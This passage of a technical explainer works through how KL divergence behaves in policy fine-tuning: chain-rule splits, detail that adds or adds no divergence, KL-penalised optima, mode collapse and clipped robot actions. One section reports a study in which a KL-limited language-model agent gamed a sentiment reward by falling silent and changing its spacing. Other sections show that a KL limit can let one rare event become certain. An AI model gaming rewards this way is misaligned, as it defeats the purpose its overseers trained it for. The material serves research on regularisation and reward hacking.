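Before using the table, an engineer has to check what the KL figure covers. If the assistant handles 100 emails a day at 0.1 nats each, the chain rule gives a total of 10 nats for the day. An event that had a 0.1% chance of happening at some point in the day could then become certain, because that requires only ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats. The engineer also has to check the order of the two distributions, because with the reference first, a limit of 0.1 nats would let the probability of the 0.1% event rise to about 10%.

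A limit on the coarse KL does not limit how much the probabilities of detailed events can change. Suppose the policy and the reference both send an email half the time and wait otherwise, but the reference attaches a confidential file to 0.1% of the emails it sends and the policy attaches one to all of them. The KL divergence over "send" and "wait" is zero, so someone who checked only that figure would miss the change. The detailed KL is 0.5 × ln 1000 ≈ 3.45 nats.

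### Other divergences obey the inequality but split differently

KL is an f-divergence, meaning that it averages a function f of the probability ratio over the reference's actions, where f is convex and f(1) = 0. For KL, f(x) is x ln x. Other f-divergences include total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and the χ²-divergence, which sums the squared differences, each divided by the reference probability. Polyanskiy and Wu prove the data processing inequality for all f-divergences.

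| Divergence | Four actions | Send or wait |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.297 | 0.193 |
| Total variation | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| χ² | 0.68 | 0.36 |

Intuitively, merging actions cannot increase KL because it cannot make it easier to guess which policy produced them. *φ-Divergences, Sufficiency, Bayes Sufficiency, and Deficiency* writes every f-divergence, including KL, as an average of "statistical information", which *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* defines as the amount by which seeing the data lowers the risk of guessing the wrong distribution. Merged data cannot lower this risk more than the full data, because anyone with the full data could merge it before guessing.

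Of these divergences, only KL has a loss that is an average over classes weighted by the policy's probabilities. For total variation, the two splits within "send" differ by 0.25, and adding 0.8 × 0.25 to the coarse value gives 0.50 rather than the correct 0.35. The χ²-divergence does split exactly, but Leinster's formula gives each class the weight policy(c)² / reference(c), which depends on the reference and can exceed 1. For "send" the weight is 1.28, so the full divergence is 0.36 + 1.28 × 0.25 = 0.68.

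Leinster proves that constant multiples of KL are the only measures that obey the chain rule with the policy's own weights, are unchanged by relabelling, are zero for identical distributions and meet a mild regularity condition. In *Axioms for relative entropy*, Longo (2026) instead assumes the data processing inequality, two rules about combined systems and a continuity condition. Apart from trivial measures, such as one that is always zero, only multiples of KL satisfy these assumptions. The result covers quantum states as well as ordinary probabilities.

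The equality test doesn't work for every f-divergence either. If the assistant used its two wordings of "send" with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, merging them would leave the total variation at 0.30, even though the assistant would still use wording A more often. The KL divergence would fall by 0.025 nats.

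## Calculating how much KL is added when actions are described in more detail

By the chain rule, splitting actions into more detailed ones raises the KL divergence by exactly the within-class KL. This increase is zero if the policy and the reference assign the same probabilities to the new detail within each original action, however much detail is added. Each addition on which those probabilities differ raises the KL, and the total can grow without limit. However, measuring the same behaviour more finely, for example by reading a motor command to more decimal places, usually raises the KL only up to a finite limit.

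### Detail that both policies fill in alike

Suppose the email assistant's log starts recording a random 128-bit identifier for each decision. "Send" and "wait" each split into about 3.4 × 10³⁸ detailed actions, and the policy's entropy rises by 128 × ln 2 = 88.7 nats. The KL divergence stays at 0.193 nats because the same generator produces the identifiers under both policies, which leaves every probability ratio unchanged.

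The detail can depend on the coarse action without adding any KL. Suppose the policy sends an email 80% of the time, the reference sends one 50% of the time, and both sign every email they send. Their signature rates also differ, but the KL over "send" and "wait" already includes that difference, so recording signatures adds nothing.

Recording an extra detail adds no KL only if the policies agree on how often it occurs within each class, which overall frequencies don't show. Suppose both policies write half their emails to colleagues and half to clients. The reference opens a random half of the emails in each group with "Hi", while the policy opens every email to a colleague that way and no email to a client. "Hi" appears in half of all emails under both policies, but recording it along with the recipient type adds ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats.

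### Detail that the policies fill in differently

While writing, an assistant makes many small two-way choices, such as "don't" or "do not", and one space or two after a full stop. Suppose the reference takes each option half the time and the policy takes the first option 60% of the time. One such choice adds

0.6 × ln (0.6 / 0.5) + 0.4 × ln (0.4 / 0.5) = 0.109 − 0.089 = 0.020 nats

If both policies make each choice independently of the others, these amounts add up:

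| Number of choices | KL added, in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 20.1 |
| 10,000 | 201 |

A single choice gives almost no evidence about which policy wrote the text. Over a thousand choices, the policy takes the first option about 600 times and the reference about 500 times, give or take 16, so counting how often the first option was taken almost always identifies the writer. The 20 nats correctly reflect how easy it is to tell the two policies apart.

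The total changes completely if the choices are linked. In each row below, any single choice is still 60/40 under the policy and 50/50 under the reference:

| How the policy makes 1,000 choices | How the reference makes them | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|
| one choice, repeated throughout | one choice, repeated throughout | 0.020 |
| independently | independently | 20.1 |
| one choice, repeated throughout | independently | 692.5 |
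| independently | one choice, repeated throughout | infinite |

When both policies settle on one style throughout, the first choice determines the other 999, so they add no KL. But a policy with a consistent style has a very large KL divergence from a reference that mixes styles at random, because that reference almost never makes a thousand matching choices. Polyanskiy and Wu show that when the reference makes each choice independently, the total is at least the sum of the divergences for the individual choices. With other references, the total can be smaller or larger than that sum, so an engineer can't calculate it from the frequency of each detail alone.

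### A detail that the reference never produces

The KL in the last row is infinite because the policy mixes the two options and the reference never does. A single new detail that only the policy writes, such as a footer, also makes the KL infinite.

KL can be infinite even if the behaviour hasn't changed much. Suppose the policy adds the footer to one email in a thousand. With that behaviour fixed, the KL is infinite if the reference never adds the footer, but only 0.22 nats if the reference adds it with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and 0.006 nats if the reference adds it once in a million emails.

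In language models, top-p sampling can create such zeros. It keeps only the most likely tokens and sets the probability of the rest to zero, so a token may have a nonzero probability under the policy but not under the reference. *Sparse but Critical* (Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) therefore compared models with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from an equal mixture of both. It never exceeds ln 2, or 0.693 nats, even when one distribution has zeros. But once two policies are easy to tell apart, further differences hardly change it.

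### Finer measurement of the same two policies

A robot's motor command is a single choice, however many decimal places the log records. For the policy N(0.5, 1) and the reference N(0, 1), each row below keeps all the cuts of the row above and adds more:

| What the log records | KL in nats |
|---|---|
| sign only | 0.075 |
| bins with cuts at −1, 0 and 1 | 0.108 |
| bins with cuts every 0.5 from −1.5 to 1.5 | 0.119 |
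| bins with cuts every 0.1 from −4 to 4 | 0.1249 |
| exact command | 0.125 |

The increases in KL shrink because both densities are nearly flat across a narrow bin. When the engineer cuts such a bin in half, each policy picks the left or right half with probability close to one half, so the new digit adds little KL. For this pair, the KL computed with narrow bins of width w is about w²/96 nats below the full KL, so halving the width removes about three quarters of the gap. Entropy, however, keeps growing without limit. Polyanskiy and Wu give a result by Rényi which implies that each halving eventually adds about ln 2 nats to the entropy of a binned command.

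The Gelfand–Yaglom–Perez theorem states that the KL divergence between any two distributions is the supremum of the binned KL divergences over all ways of dividing the actions into finitely many bins. Ghurye's result for densities is a special case. *The problem of infinite information flow* (2025) uses this supremum as the definition of KL, so that the finite sum covers every kind of action. *On a Gel'fand-Yaglom-Peres theorem for f-divergences* (2009) proves the corresponding result for all f-divergences, and Dukkipati, Bhatnagar and Murty prove it for Rényi divergences of order greater than one in *Gelfand-Yaglom-Perez Theorem for Generalized Relative Entropies*.

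The proof first uses the data processing inequality to show that no set of bins can give more than the full KL. Polyanskiy and Wu then group actions by the ratio of their probabilities under the two policies. Merging actions with the same ratio loses no KL, so merging actions with nearly the same ratio loses very little, and narrower groups bring the binned KL arbitrarily close to the full KL. Bins therefore need to be narrow only where the ratio changes quickly.

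Adding bins doesn't recover the full KL if the bins leave out a relevant part of the action. If the log records the strength of the robot's command but not its direction, the KL approaches 0.014 nats as the bins get narrower. Recording only the direction gives more than five times as much. For the KL to approach the full 0.125 nats, the bins must eventually separate any two different commands.

For a Cauchy policy and a Gaussian reference, the supremum is infinite. The negative log of the Gaussian density grows like x², while the Cauchy density falls only like 1/x², so the average of x² under the Cauchy policy is infinite. *Testing the Isotropic Cauchy Hypothesis* (2024) derives the result this way. Even with only two bins, the KL grows as the cuts move outward. For a standard Cauchy policy and the reference N(0, 1), recording only whether the action lies beyond ±10 gives 3.1 nats, beyond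 ±100 gives 31.8, and beyond ±1,000 gives 318. If the policy and reference are swapped, the full KL is only 0.26 nats.

The theorem also applies to the thousand writing choices. If the assistant was already making them and the log only starts recording them, the KL can't exceed the divergence between the two complete behaviours, which include every choice. If the engineer gives the assistant new choices, such as a font for each paragraph, the complete behaviours change and the old upper bound no longer applies.

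### KL does not depend on whether a detail matters

KL depends only on probabilities, so the thousand writing choices count toward it even if they seem irrelevant. A difference in punctuation habits can add as much KL as a difference in plans.

*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of models naming what is in a picture of a small cat. The reference mostly answers "cat", one policy mostly answers "kitten" and another mostly answers "table". If each model gives its most likely word a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three words in the vocabulary 0.01, both policies are 4.39 nats from the reference, even though "kitten" is a reasonable answer and "table" is wrong.

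KL divergence is invariant under one-to-one changes of labels, so it cannot depend on what words mean. For example, swapping the labels "kitten" and "table" throughout leaves every KL divergence unchanged. Na and colleagues replace KL with a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Someone has to specify the distance between each pair of words, and those distances supply the information about meaning that KL lacks.

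Language models show why a divergence figure needs this extra information. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with versions trained to be assistants. For one model, the token the assistant chose was also the base model's most likely token at 77.7% of positions, averaged over 1,000 examples. The tokens that changed most were largely stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However".

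*Sparse but Critical* found a similarly uneven pattern in models trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. In one model, more than 83% of token positions had almost no divergence from the base model. Yet inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers recovered the accuracy gains from training, and replacing a similarly small number of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices removed those gains.

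The type of word isn't a reliable guide either. In *Sparse but Critical*, "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, although most of its occurrences had low divergence. Lin and colleagues include "cannot" and "sorry" among the changed tokens they describe as stylistic, but these words can begin a refusal. To call a detail irrelevant, an engineer has to check whether the reward or later events depend on it.

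An experiment on spacing shows how easily that check can go wrong. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The agent received rewards when a simulated student's replies had positive sentiment, and its KL from the base model Mixtral could not exceed a fixed total per conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. The agent also switched from double to single spacing.

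The spacing was relevant in the strict sense, although it looks trivial, because each conversation ended after 256 tokens and single spacing left room for more rewarded replies. The agent used one KL allowance for both the spacing habit and abandoning the conversation, and the total did not show how much went to each.

### What 20 nats would permit if spent on one event

Suppose an engineer sees that harmless wording differences produce about 20 nats of KL per document and sets the KL limit at that level to allow for them. The limit applies to the total KL, whether or not it comes from wording. A policy that copied the reference's wording exactly could therefore make one event certain even if its reference probability were e⁻²⁰, or about one in 485 million, because this adds ln(1 / e⁻²⁰) = 20 nats.

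If the reference policy wrote a thousand documents a day, the event would happen about once in 1,300 years. The policy could make it happen in every document without exceeding the KL limit. By the event bound, an event with a reference probability of e⁻⁴⁰ (about four in a billion billion) could happen in 52% of the policy's documents.

These figures use the reference model's probabilities, which may differ from how often people do the same thing. Cohen and colleagues also trained agents with a limit of 10 nats, which is enough to make an event with a probability of one in 22,026 certain. These agents switched to frequent silence with moderate success. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher stays silent like this in even one of 22,000 real conversations, and infer that the base model makes simple behaviours like silence more likely than its training data would justify. Such behaviours would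 then use fewer nats than if the model's probabilities matched how often people do them.

The average KL per choice can be the same for many small changes as for one large one. Twenty nats over a thousand choices averages 0.02 nats per choice, whether the policy shifts every choice slightly or uses all 20 nats on the first choice and then copies the reference. To test this, Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations while keeping the total KL limit fixed, which lowered the KL per token. Empty replies remained about as common under the 10-nat limit and became more common under the 20-nat limit. Most of the KL came from the first few replies, and once the agent had switched to silence, staying silent added little more. They advise engineers to judge fine-tuning by the total KL instead of the KL per token.

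## Predicting whether training will pay for irrelevant detail

A KL penalty can still be useful when actions are described finely, because training chooses the policy, even though finer descriptions can raise the KL divergence between two given policies without limit. If the reward and everything that happens next are the same for all members of a class, the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty gives those members the same relative probabilities as the reference policy does, so the extra detail adds nothing to the penalty. In practice, detail may still add to the penalty, because training rarely reaches the exact optimum and rewards often depend on wording or length.

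### The optimal policy copies the reference within each class

For a coefficient β above zero, the policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence is

optimal(a) = reference(a) × exp[ r(a) / β ] / Z

where r(a) is the reward for action a, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this formula for r(a) and substituting the result into the objective gives

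expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference) = β ln Z − β × KL(policy ‖ optimal)

The last term is zero only when the policy equals the optimal one, so no policy can score more than β ln Z.

If all members of a class earn the same reward, the formula multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor, so their proportions don't change. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) makes the same point about correct answers: if the reference gives one correct answer k times the probability of another, so does the optimal policy.

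In the email example, the reference gives each of the four actions a probability of 0.25. If sending has a reward of 1, waiting has a reward of 0, and β is 1, then before division by Z, each wording of "send" has weight 0.25 × e = 0.680 and each wording of "wait" has weight 0.25. Z is the sum of these four weights, 1.859. The optimal policy sends with probability 0.731, split evenly between the two wordings. Its KL divergence from the reference is 0.111 nats, and its score is 0.731 − 0.111 = 0.620, which equals ln 1.859.

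Suppose "send" has a thousand wordings, and the reference still sends half the time. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of every wording by 1.462, however unevenly the reference spreads that half among them. It still sends with probability 0.731, and the KL and the score don't change.

The chain rule gives the same result without the formula. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, a study of how the software around a web agent affects what it learns, use it to divide the objective into

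[ expected reward − β × coarse KL ] − β × within-class KL

The bracket depends only on how often the policy picks each class. The within-class KL can't be negative, and the policy can make it zero by matching the reference within each class, whatever the class frequencies. The best detailed policy therefore chooses classes like the best coarse policy and details within each class like the reference, and the detailed and coarse problems have the same optimal value.

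When an action affects later situations, Mu and colleagues require every member of a class to have the same immediate reward, the same probability of leading to each next situation, and the same discount on later rewards. A version of the theorem also covers the denoising steps of a diffusion policy if only the final action matters.

### The cost of drift away from the optimum

A policy's objective falls short of the maximum by β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. Since the optimal policy distributes probability within each class as the reference does, the chain rule divides this shortfall into a part from choosing classes in the wrong proportions and a part equal to β times the policy's within-class KL divergence from the reference.

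The trained policy from the first table sends with wording A 60% of the time and with wording B 20% of the time. With β = 1, it scores 0.1175 below the optimum. Sending too often accounts for 0.0129 of this gap, and the preference for wording A accounts for 0.1046. Mu and colleagues show that over many steps such losses add up along the policy's own path, so drift lowers the score most in the situations the policy reaches most often.

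The larger β is, the more strongly training penalizes the drift. The thousand independent wording choices that added 20.1 nats would add 2.0 to the penalty at β = 0.1, twice the reward for sending, but only 0.02 at β = 0.001.

A policy can also drop most of the reference's options with little penalty. If it keeps wordings that make up 1% of the reference's probability in a class and drops the rest, the within-class KL is ln 100 = 4.6 nats, so the penalty is only 0.0046 at β = 0.001. *ARMOR* (2026) gives this as one reason KL penalties fail in practice. The penalty discourages outputs that are unlikely under the reference, but it does little to stop a policy from collapsing onto a few "shortcut" solutions that the reference already produces.

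### A uniform reference over a longer list is a different reference

The theorem assumes that the reference's total probability for each class stays the same when the list of actions grows. An engineer who replaces the reference with a uniform distribution over the longer list changes those totals. The optimum then depends on how many wordings each action happens to have, as this table shows for β = 1:

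| Reference | Reference sends | Optimal policy sends | KL in nats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 wordings of each action, equally likely | 50% | 73.1% | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| 1,000 wordings of "send" sharing 50%, 2 of "wait" sharing 50% | 50% | 73.1% | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| uniform over 1,000 wordings of "send" and 2 of "wait" | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.0005 | 0.999 |
| uniform over 2 wordings of "send" and 1,000 of "wait" | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.002 | 0.003 |

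In the last row, the assistant almost never sends an email, although only sending earns a reward. An entropy bonus has the same effect. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) writes the negative KL as the policy's entropy plus the average log-probability that the reference gives to the policy's actions. An entropy bonus includes only the first term. The second term would offset the entropy gained by spreading an action over many wordings, so without it the bonus favours actions with many variants.

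### Rewards that respond to wording or length

If the reward differs between wordings in the same class, the optimal policy changes their proportions. An extra reward of d for one wording multiplies its odds against the others by exp(d / β). Suppose the reference policy uses wordings A and B equally often, and a reward model gives A 1.05 and B 1.00. The optimal policy then uses A in 51% of its emails at β = 1, 62% at β = 0.1 and 99.3% at β = 0.01. When β is small, a bias too slight to notice in the reward model can therefore determine the wording.

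Discounting reward at each token makes length matter even if the reward model's score doesn't depend on it. With a discount factor of 0.999 per token, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.905 after 100 tokens and 0.549 after 600. If the KL term is not discounted and β is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the 100-token reply over the 600-token one by about 35.

Some training methods use a signal that depends on wording by design. In the self-distillation method that Nicolicioiu and colleagues study, a copy of the model is given one correct answer and scores new answers token by token. Answers that resemble the example score higher, and the example is more likely to be a common kind of answer. They prove that the optimal policy for this objective can make common correct answers more dominant than they were in the reference policy. In a toy problem with two equally rewarded groups of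 actions, self-distillation collapsed onto one group at every KL coefficient they tried, while GRPO covered both groups whenever the coefficient was above zero.

Wording can also affect what the model writes next. In *Sparse but Critical*, replacing about 29 tokens in each of a trained model's answers with the base model's tokens removed the accuracy gain, although most of the replacements looked reasonable and some were interchangeable with the originals to a human reader. Every later token depended on these replacements, so they weren't irrelevant in the theorem's sense. An engineer can still apply the theorem by treating the whole response as the action and grouping responses by final answer, if only the final answer affects the reward and what follows.

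### Training that stops short of the optimum

The theorem describes where training should end, but the path there can change proportions within a class. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a policy with one adjustable score for each outcome, trained by gradient ascent on the reward alone. For two outcomes i and j with the same reward,

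rate of change of ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (reward − average reward) × (pᵢ − pⱼ)

If two outcomes earn the same above-average reward, training makes the more probable one even more likely relative to the other. Suppose the assistant starts with probability 0.3 of sending an email with wording A, 0.2 of sending it with wording B, and 0.5 of waiting, which it can do in only one way. Both wordings earn the same reward. As training raises the total probability of sending to 95%, wording A's share of sent emails rises from 60% to about 73%, and at 99% it reaches about 83%.

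Collapse comes from combining the objective with ordinary gradient steps. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that natural gradient ascent, which adjusts each step for how strongly the scores affect the probabilities, preserves the ratios between equally rewarded options under the same objective. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that collapse follows from the objective itself, regardless of the optimisation algorithm.

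Sinha and colleagues also argue that a KL penalty opposes the pressure towards collapse without removing it. In their simple model, the penalty restores the reference policy's proportions of different wordings if training continues to the optimum. But this can be slow, because a rare wording seldom appears in the samples and so has little effect on the gradient.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, provide the closest practical test. They built a benchmark of five kinds of problem with several correct solutions, where a program checks each answer and identifies which solution it uses. All correct solutions earn the same reward. Their diversity measure is the probability that two correct answers to a problem use different solutions. For a three-billion-parameter model, they compared diversity before and after training with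 three algorithms on each kind of problem, and it fell in 14 of the 15 cases.

They then trained a smaller model with KL penalties, using six coefficients from 0.001 to 0.3. On a planning task, the initial model's diversity was 0.91. It fell to 0.000 after training without the penalty but was 0.931 after training with a coefficient of 0.3. This agrees with the theorem's prediction, although a similar diversity score doesn't prove that the model kept the same proportions.

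On algebra problems, the same coefficient gave a diversity of only 0.099, and the model found at least one correct answer in eight attempts on 20.7% of problems. A method that kept training on one stored example of each solution reached 81.6%, with a diversity of 0.039. A large coefficient preserves detail but also limits how much the substance can improve. With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimal policy at β = 0.3 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1 / 0.3), or about 28, which may not be enough if the reference policy is rarely correct.

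### Shared weights can link style to substance

The theorem assumes the policy can set its class probabilities and its details separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for both. Suppose a very limited network can raise or lower the score of send-A but must leave the other three actions equally likely. With the uniform reference and β = 1, its best policy sends only 59.6% of the time and uses wording A for 66% of those emails. The KL is 0.050 nats, of which 0.031 comes from wording. Even the network's best policy has some KL from irrelevant detail, because it can't send more often without favouring wording A.

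*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* found a more serious version of this problem in policies that choose each token from the previous one alone. For all eight random base models, KL-penalised training made nearly all outputs valid but drove entropy towards zero. Other policies of the same kind were much closer to the ideal distribution, although one produced valid outputs only 43% of the time.

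Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, show how a change in style can cause mistakes. Their model chooses between two answers and can express each in several equivalent ways, such as "4" and "four". They compare reward training with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate a teacher's example answers. If the model starts with no preference among equivalent expressions, exact reward training never creates one, because equally likely expressions get equal updates. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns the teacher's preferences and applies them to other prompts too, because it uses the same weights for all of them. A favoured expression of the wrong answer can then outscore every expression of the right one. Liang and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, this causes errors on a task the model had mastered, even though every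 example was correct.

Their proof concerns a linear model without a KL penalty, and real language models start with many style preferences. But drift also spread through shared weights in an experiment with real models. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) left tokens with high entropy and high KL out of the loss during supervised fine-tuning. Their KL still rose because training on the other tokens changed the weights, so the experimenters had to add a separate KL penalty on the excluded tokens.

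*SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) shows that for a small weight update, the KL on prompts outside the training task is roughly a quadratic function of the update, so doubling the update makes that KL about four times as large. The KL also depends on the update's direction, and some updates barely change the model's outputs on these prompts while others of the same size change them a lot.

### KL limits and stopping rules count every kind of drift

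Some engineers set a maximum KL or stop training when KL reaches a threshold. The best policy within a fixed limit also copies the reference's details, because that policy is optimal for some penalty coefficient. But if training has already changed the details, less of the allowed KL remains for useful changes.

With a KL limit of 0.111 nats, the assistant could send 73.1% of the time if it kept the reference's even split between wordings. If it has drifted to wording A in 75% of the emails it sends and can't undo this, it reaches the limit when it sends 62% of the time. A stopping rule would end training there, even though a better policy with the same KL exists.

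Chen, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, found evidence of such waste in mathematical reasoning. They first trained a model aggressively on a fixed batch of its own answers, without a tight KL constraint. They then used the trained model to teach the original, while limiting how far the original could move. The student performed at least as well as the teacher, with a much smaller KL. When they instead tightened the constraint in the first stage, the best performance fell.

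Much of the teacher's KL was therefore unnecessary for its accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show whether that part came from wording or from changes in substance that didn't help. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) similarly fixes a drift budget before supervised fine-tuning and argues that common methods differ in how effectively they use it.

### Where drift falls during fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate drift in few tokens. In *Sparse but Critical*, a model trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, showed almost no divergence at more than 83% of positions. A model trained from the same 32-billion-parameter base with another recipe, SimpleRL, showed almost none at more than 98%. A KL penalty therefore can't be the only cause of this concentration. The comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because the two recipes also limit updates differently.

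In both models, the average divergence was highest near the start of the response and rose slightly again near the end. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions and raised the divergence throughout the response. *The Imitation Game* (2026) also found that GRPO shifted tokens much less often than supervised fine-tuning did. It counted a token as shifted if the base model ranked it below third.

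To match the SimpleRL model's accuracy gain, the base model's answers needed about 38 tokens each from that model, or 3.9% of the tokens. Matching the DAPO model's gain needed about 280 tokens per answer, or 7.8%. The DAPO model's accuracy had risen more, from 8% to about 45%, compared with about 26% for SimpleRL.

For models trained to be assistants, *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) confirms Lin and colleagues' finding that training mainly changes stylistic tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) looked at the tokens that a base model still favours more than its safety-trained version does, and found mostly formatting and punctuation.

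These studies count or list tokens, so they don't measure how much of the KL is within-class. The benchmark from d'Aliberti and colleagues could be used to measure this directly, because its checker assigns each correct answer to a class. An engineer could treat each incorrect answer as its own class, then subtract the class-level KL from the total KL to find how much comes from different ways of writing the same solution.

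## Classifying changes to robot actions: clipping, directions and rotations

Software may rescale a policy network's output, cut off large values, or turn a vector into a direction or a rotation before sending a command to the robot's motors. Such a step is one-to-one, and leaves KL unchanged, if the network's output can be recovered from only the command and the robot's current state. Otherwise, the step merges outputs and can lower KL. Training code often computes KL from the network's outputs, so the result can include differences that never reach the motors.

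### Rescaling, thresholds and increments

A single robot can combine one-to-one steps with steps that merge actions. In *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation to pick up and push a block, then ran them on a real seven-joint arm. The software multiplies each output by a constant, which for joint velocities in the picking task is 1.0 in simulation and 0.20 on the real arm. The two policies being compared share the same constant, so the KL divergence between them doesn't change, even though the real arm receives commands a fifth as large.

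Different network outputs can have the same effect on the gripper. In simulation, a negative number closes it and any other number opens it. Azimi and colleagues changed the thresholds for the real arm, so that an output below −0.2 closes the gripper, 0.9 or more opens it, and anything in between leaves it as it was. Which outputs have the same effect now depends on whether the gripper is already open, so an engineer must recalculate the KL between gripper commands even though the network hasn't changed.

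Software can also express a target as a position or as an increment (a change from the current position). Both policies start from the same position, so converting between the two forms is one-to-one. The same is true of a planned sequence of moves, because adding up the increments, starting from the current position, gives the positions, and subtracting neighbouring positions gives the increments.

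Converting increments to positions leaves the KL of the whole sequence unchanged, but the coordinates become correlated. Suppose the policy draws two independent increments from N(0.5, 1) and the reference draws them from N(0, 1). The total KL is 0.25 nats. The KL is 0.125 nats for the first position alone and 0.25 for the second alone. Adding these gives 0.375, which is too high. The correct sum uses the KL of the second position given the first, which is 0.125.

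Training can go better or worse when actions are described differently, even if the KL is unchanged. In *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained more than 500 models to imitate demonstrations and ran over 13,000 trials on real robots. Increments measured from the start of each planned sequence worked better than increments measured from the previous step, by more than 10% on average. They attribute this to the network's errors, which add up when step-by-step increments are summed, so the worst-case error grows in proportion to the length of the sequence.

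### Clipping merges everything beyond the limit

Clipping replaces every output beyond a limit with that limit. In *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, Fujita and Maeda (2018) describe the result as a distribution with nonzero probability at each limit and the original density between them. The KL divergence between two clipped policies therefore has one term for each limit and an integral over the actions between them.

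Suppose the policy is N(3, 1), the reference is N(2, 1), and actions are clipped to limits at −1 and 1. Before clipping, the KL is (3 − 2)² / 2 = 0.5 nats. The log ratio of the two densities at x is x − 2.5, so the interval between the limits contributes the integral of p(x) × (x − 2.5) from −1 to 1 to the KL after clipping, where p is the policy's density before clipping.

| Command sent to the motor | Policy | Reference | Contribution in nats |
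|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 1 | 0.97725 | 0.84134 | 0.1463 |
| between −1 and 1 | 0.02272 | 0.15731 | −0.0425 |
| exactly −1 | 0.00003 | 0.00135 | −0.0001 |

The total is 0.104 nats. Nearly all of it comes from differences in how often the policies saturate (send a command at a limit). Recording only which of the three rows occurred would give 0.102 nats, and the exact values between the limits add 0.0015.

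The other 0.396 nats measured how far the outputs overshot the upper limit. If the policy's mean moves to 10, the KL between outputs rises to 32 nats. The KL between commands still can't exceed ln(1 / 0.84134) = 0.173 nats, which is its value when the policy always sends 1.

In theory, a KL penalty on the outputs doesn't have to penalize overshoot, because the optimal policy keeps the reference's relative probabilities among all outputs above 1, but a Gaussian can't do this. Saturating at the upper limit 97.7% of the time is possible with a KL divergence of only 0.102 nats, but a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 needs 0.5 nats. If training can also adjust the standard deviation, the minimum for a Gaussian is 0.181 nats, reached with mean 2.38 and standard deviation 0.69.

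Overshoot can also cause software that uses KL to set the learning rate to adjust it in the wrong direction. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) gives default settings for PPO, a common algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. Under these settings, the software divides the learning rate by 1.5 when the average KL exceeds 0.02 nats and multiplies it by 1.5 when the average is below 0.005. Suppose an update moves the policy's mean from 3 to 3.25 in the clipping example. The KL between outputs is 0.031 nats, so the software lowers the learning rate, but the KL between commands is below 0.004 nats, so using that value would raise it.

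*GenPO++* (2026) addresses a similar gap explicitly. Its policy samples a pair of vectors but executes only the first. The method uses the KL of the pair as an upper bound on the KL of the executed action, and sets a slightly larger KL target in tasks with many action dimensions so that updates don't become too small.

### When overshoot matters

Overshoot can be ignored only if nothing after the clipping step depends on it. Fujita and Maeda note that some rewards penalise large outputs even when the overshoot doesn't affect the robot's motion. A policy can also receive its own previous action as an input, as in the experiments of Azimi and colleagues. If the software stores the unclipped value, overshoot can influence the next decision.

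Fujita and Maeda improved training by using the fact that how far an output overshoots a limit doesn't affect the robot's action. Policy-gradient methods adjust the network using the gradient of each action's log-probability. When an output fell beyond a limit, they replaced its log-density with the log-probability of being clipped to that limit. This reduces the variance of the gradient estimate without changing its average. With PPO and 50 runs per task, the change significantly improved learning on seven of ten simulated tasks.

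Tanh squashing keeps commands within the limits without making different commands identical. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared it with clipping and found that tanh did slightly better overall and 30% better on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They suspect that the main cause was smaller actions at the start of training, so the result isn't evidence about KL. They also tried several KL penalties and limits, which made no significant difference except on HalfCheetah. They conjecture that PPO already restricts updates enough.

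Unlike clipping, redrawing an output until it falls within the limits rescales each policy by its own factor, as the email filter does when it redraws blocked actions. In this example, the policy's density is rescaled by 44 and the reference's by 6.4. The KL falls to 0.064 nats here, but it can rise in other cases.

### Directions discard length

A game character or a drone may need only a direction to move in. A common method is to draw a vector from a Gaussian and divide it by its length. This merges all vectors that point the same way. The lost KL is the divergence between the two policies' distributions of length given the direction, averaged over the directions the policy chooses.

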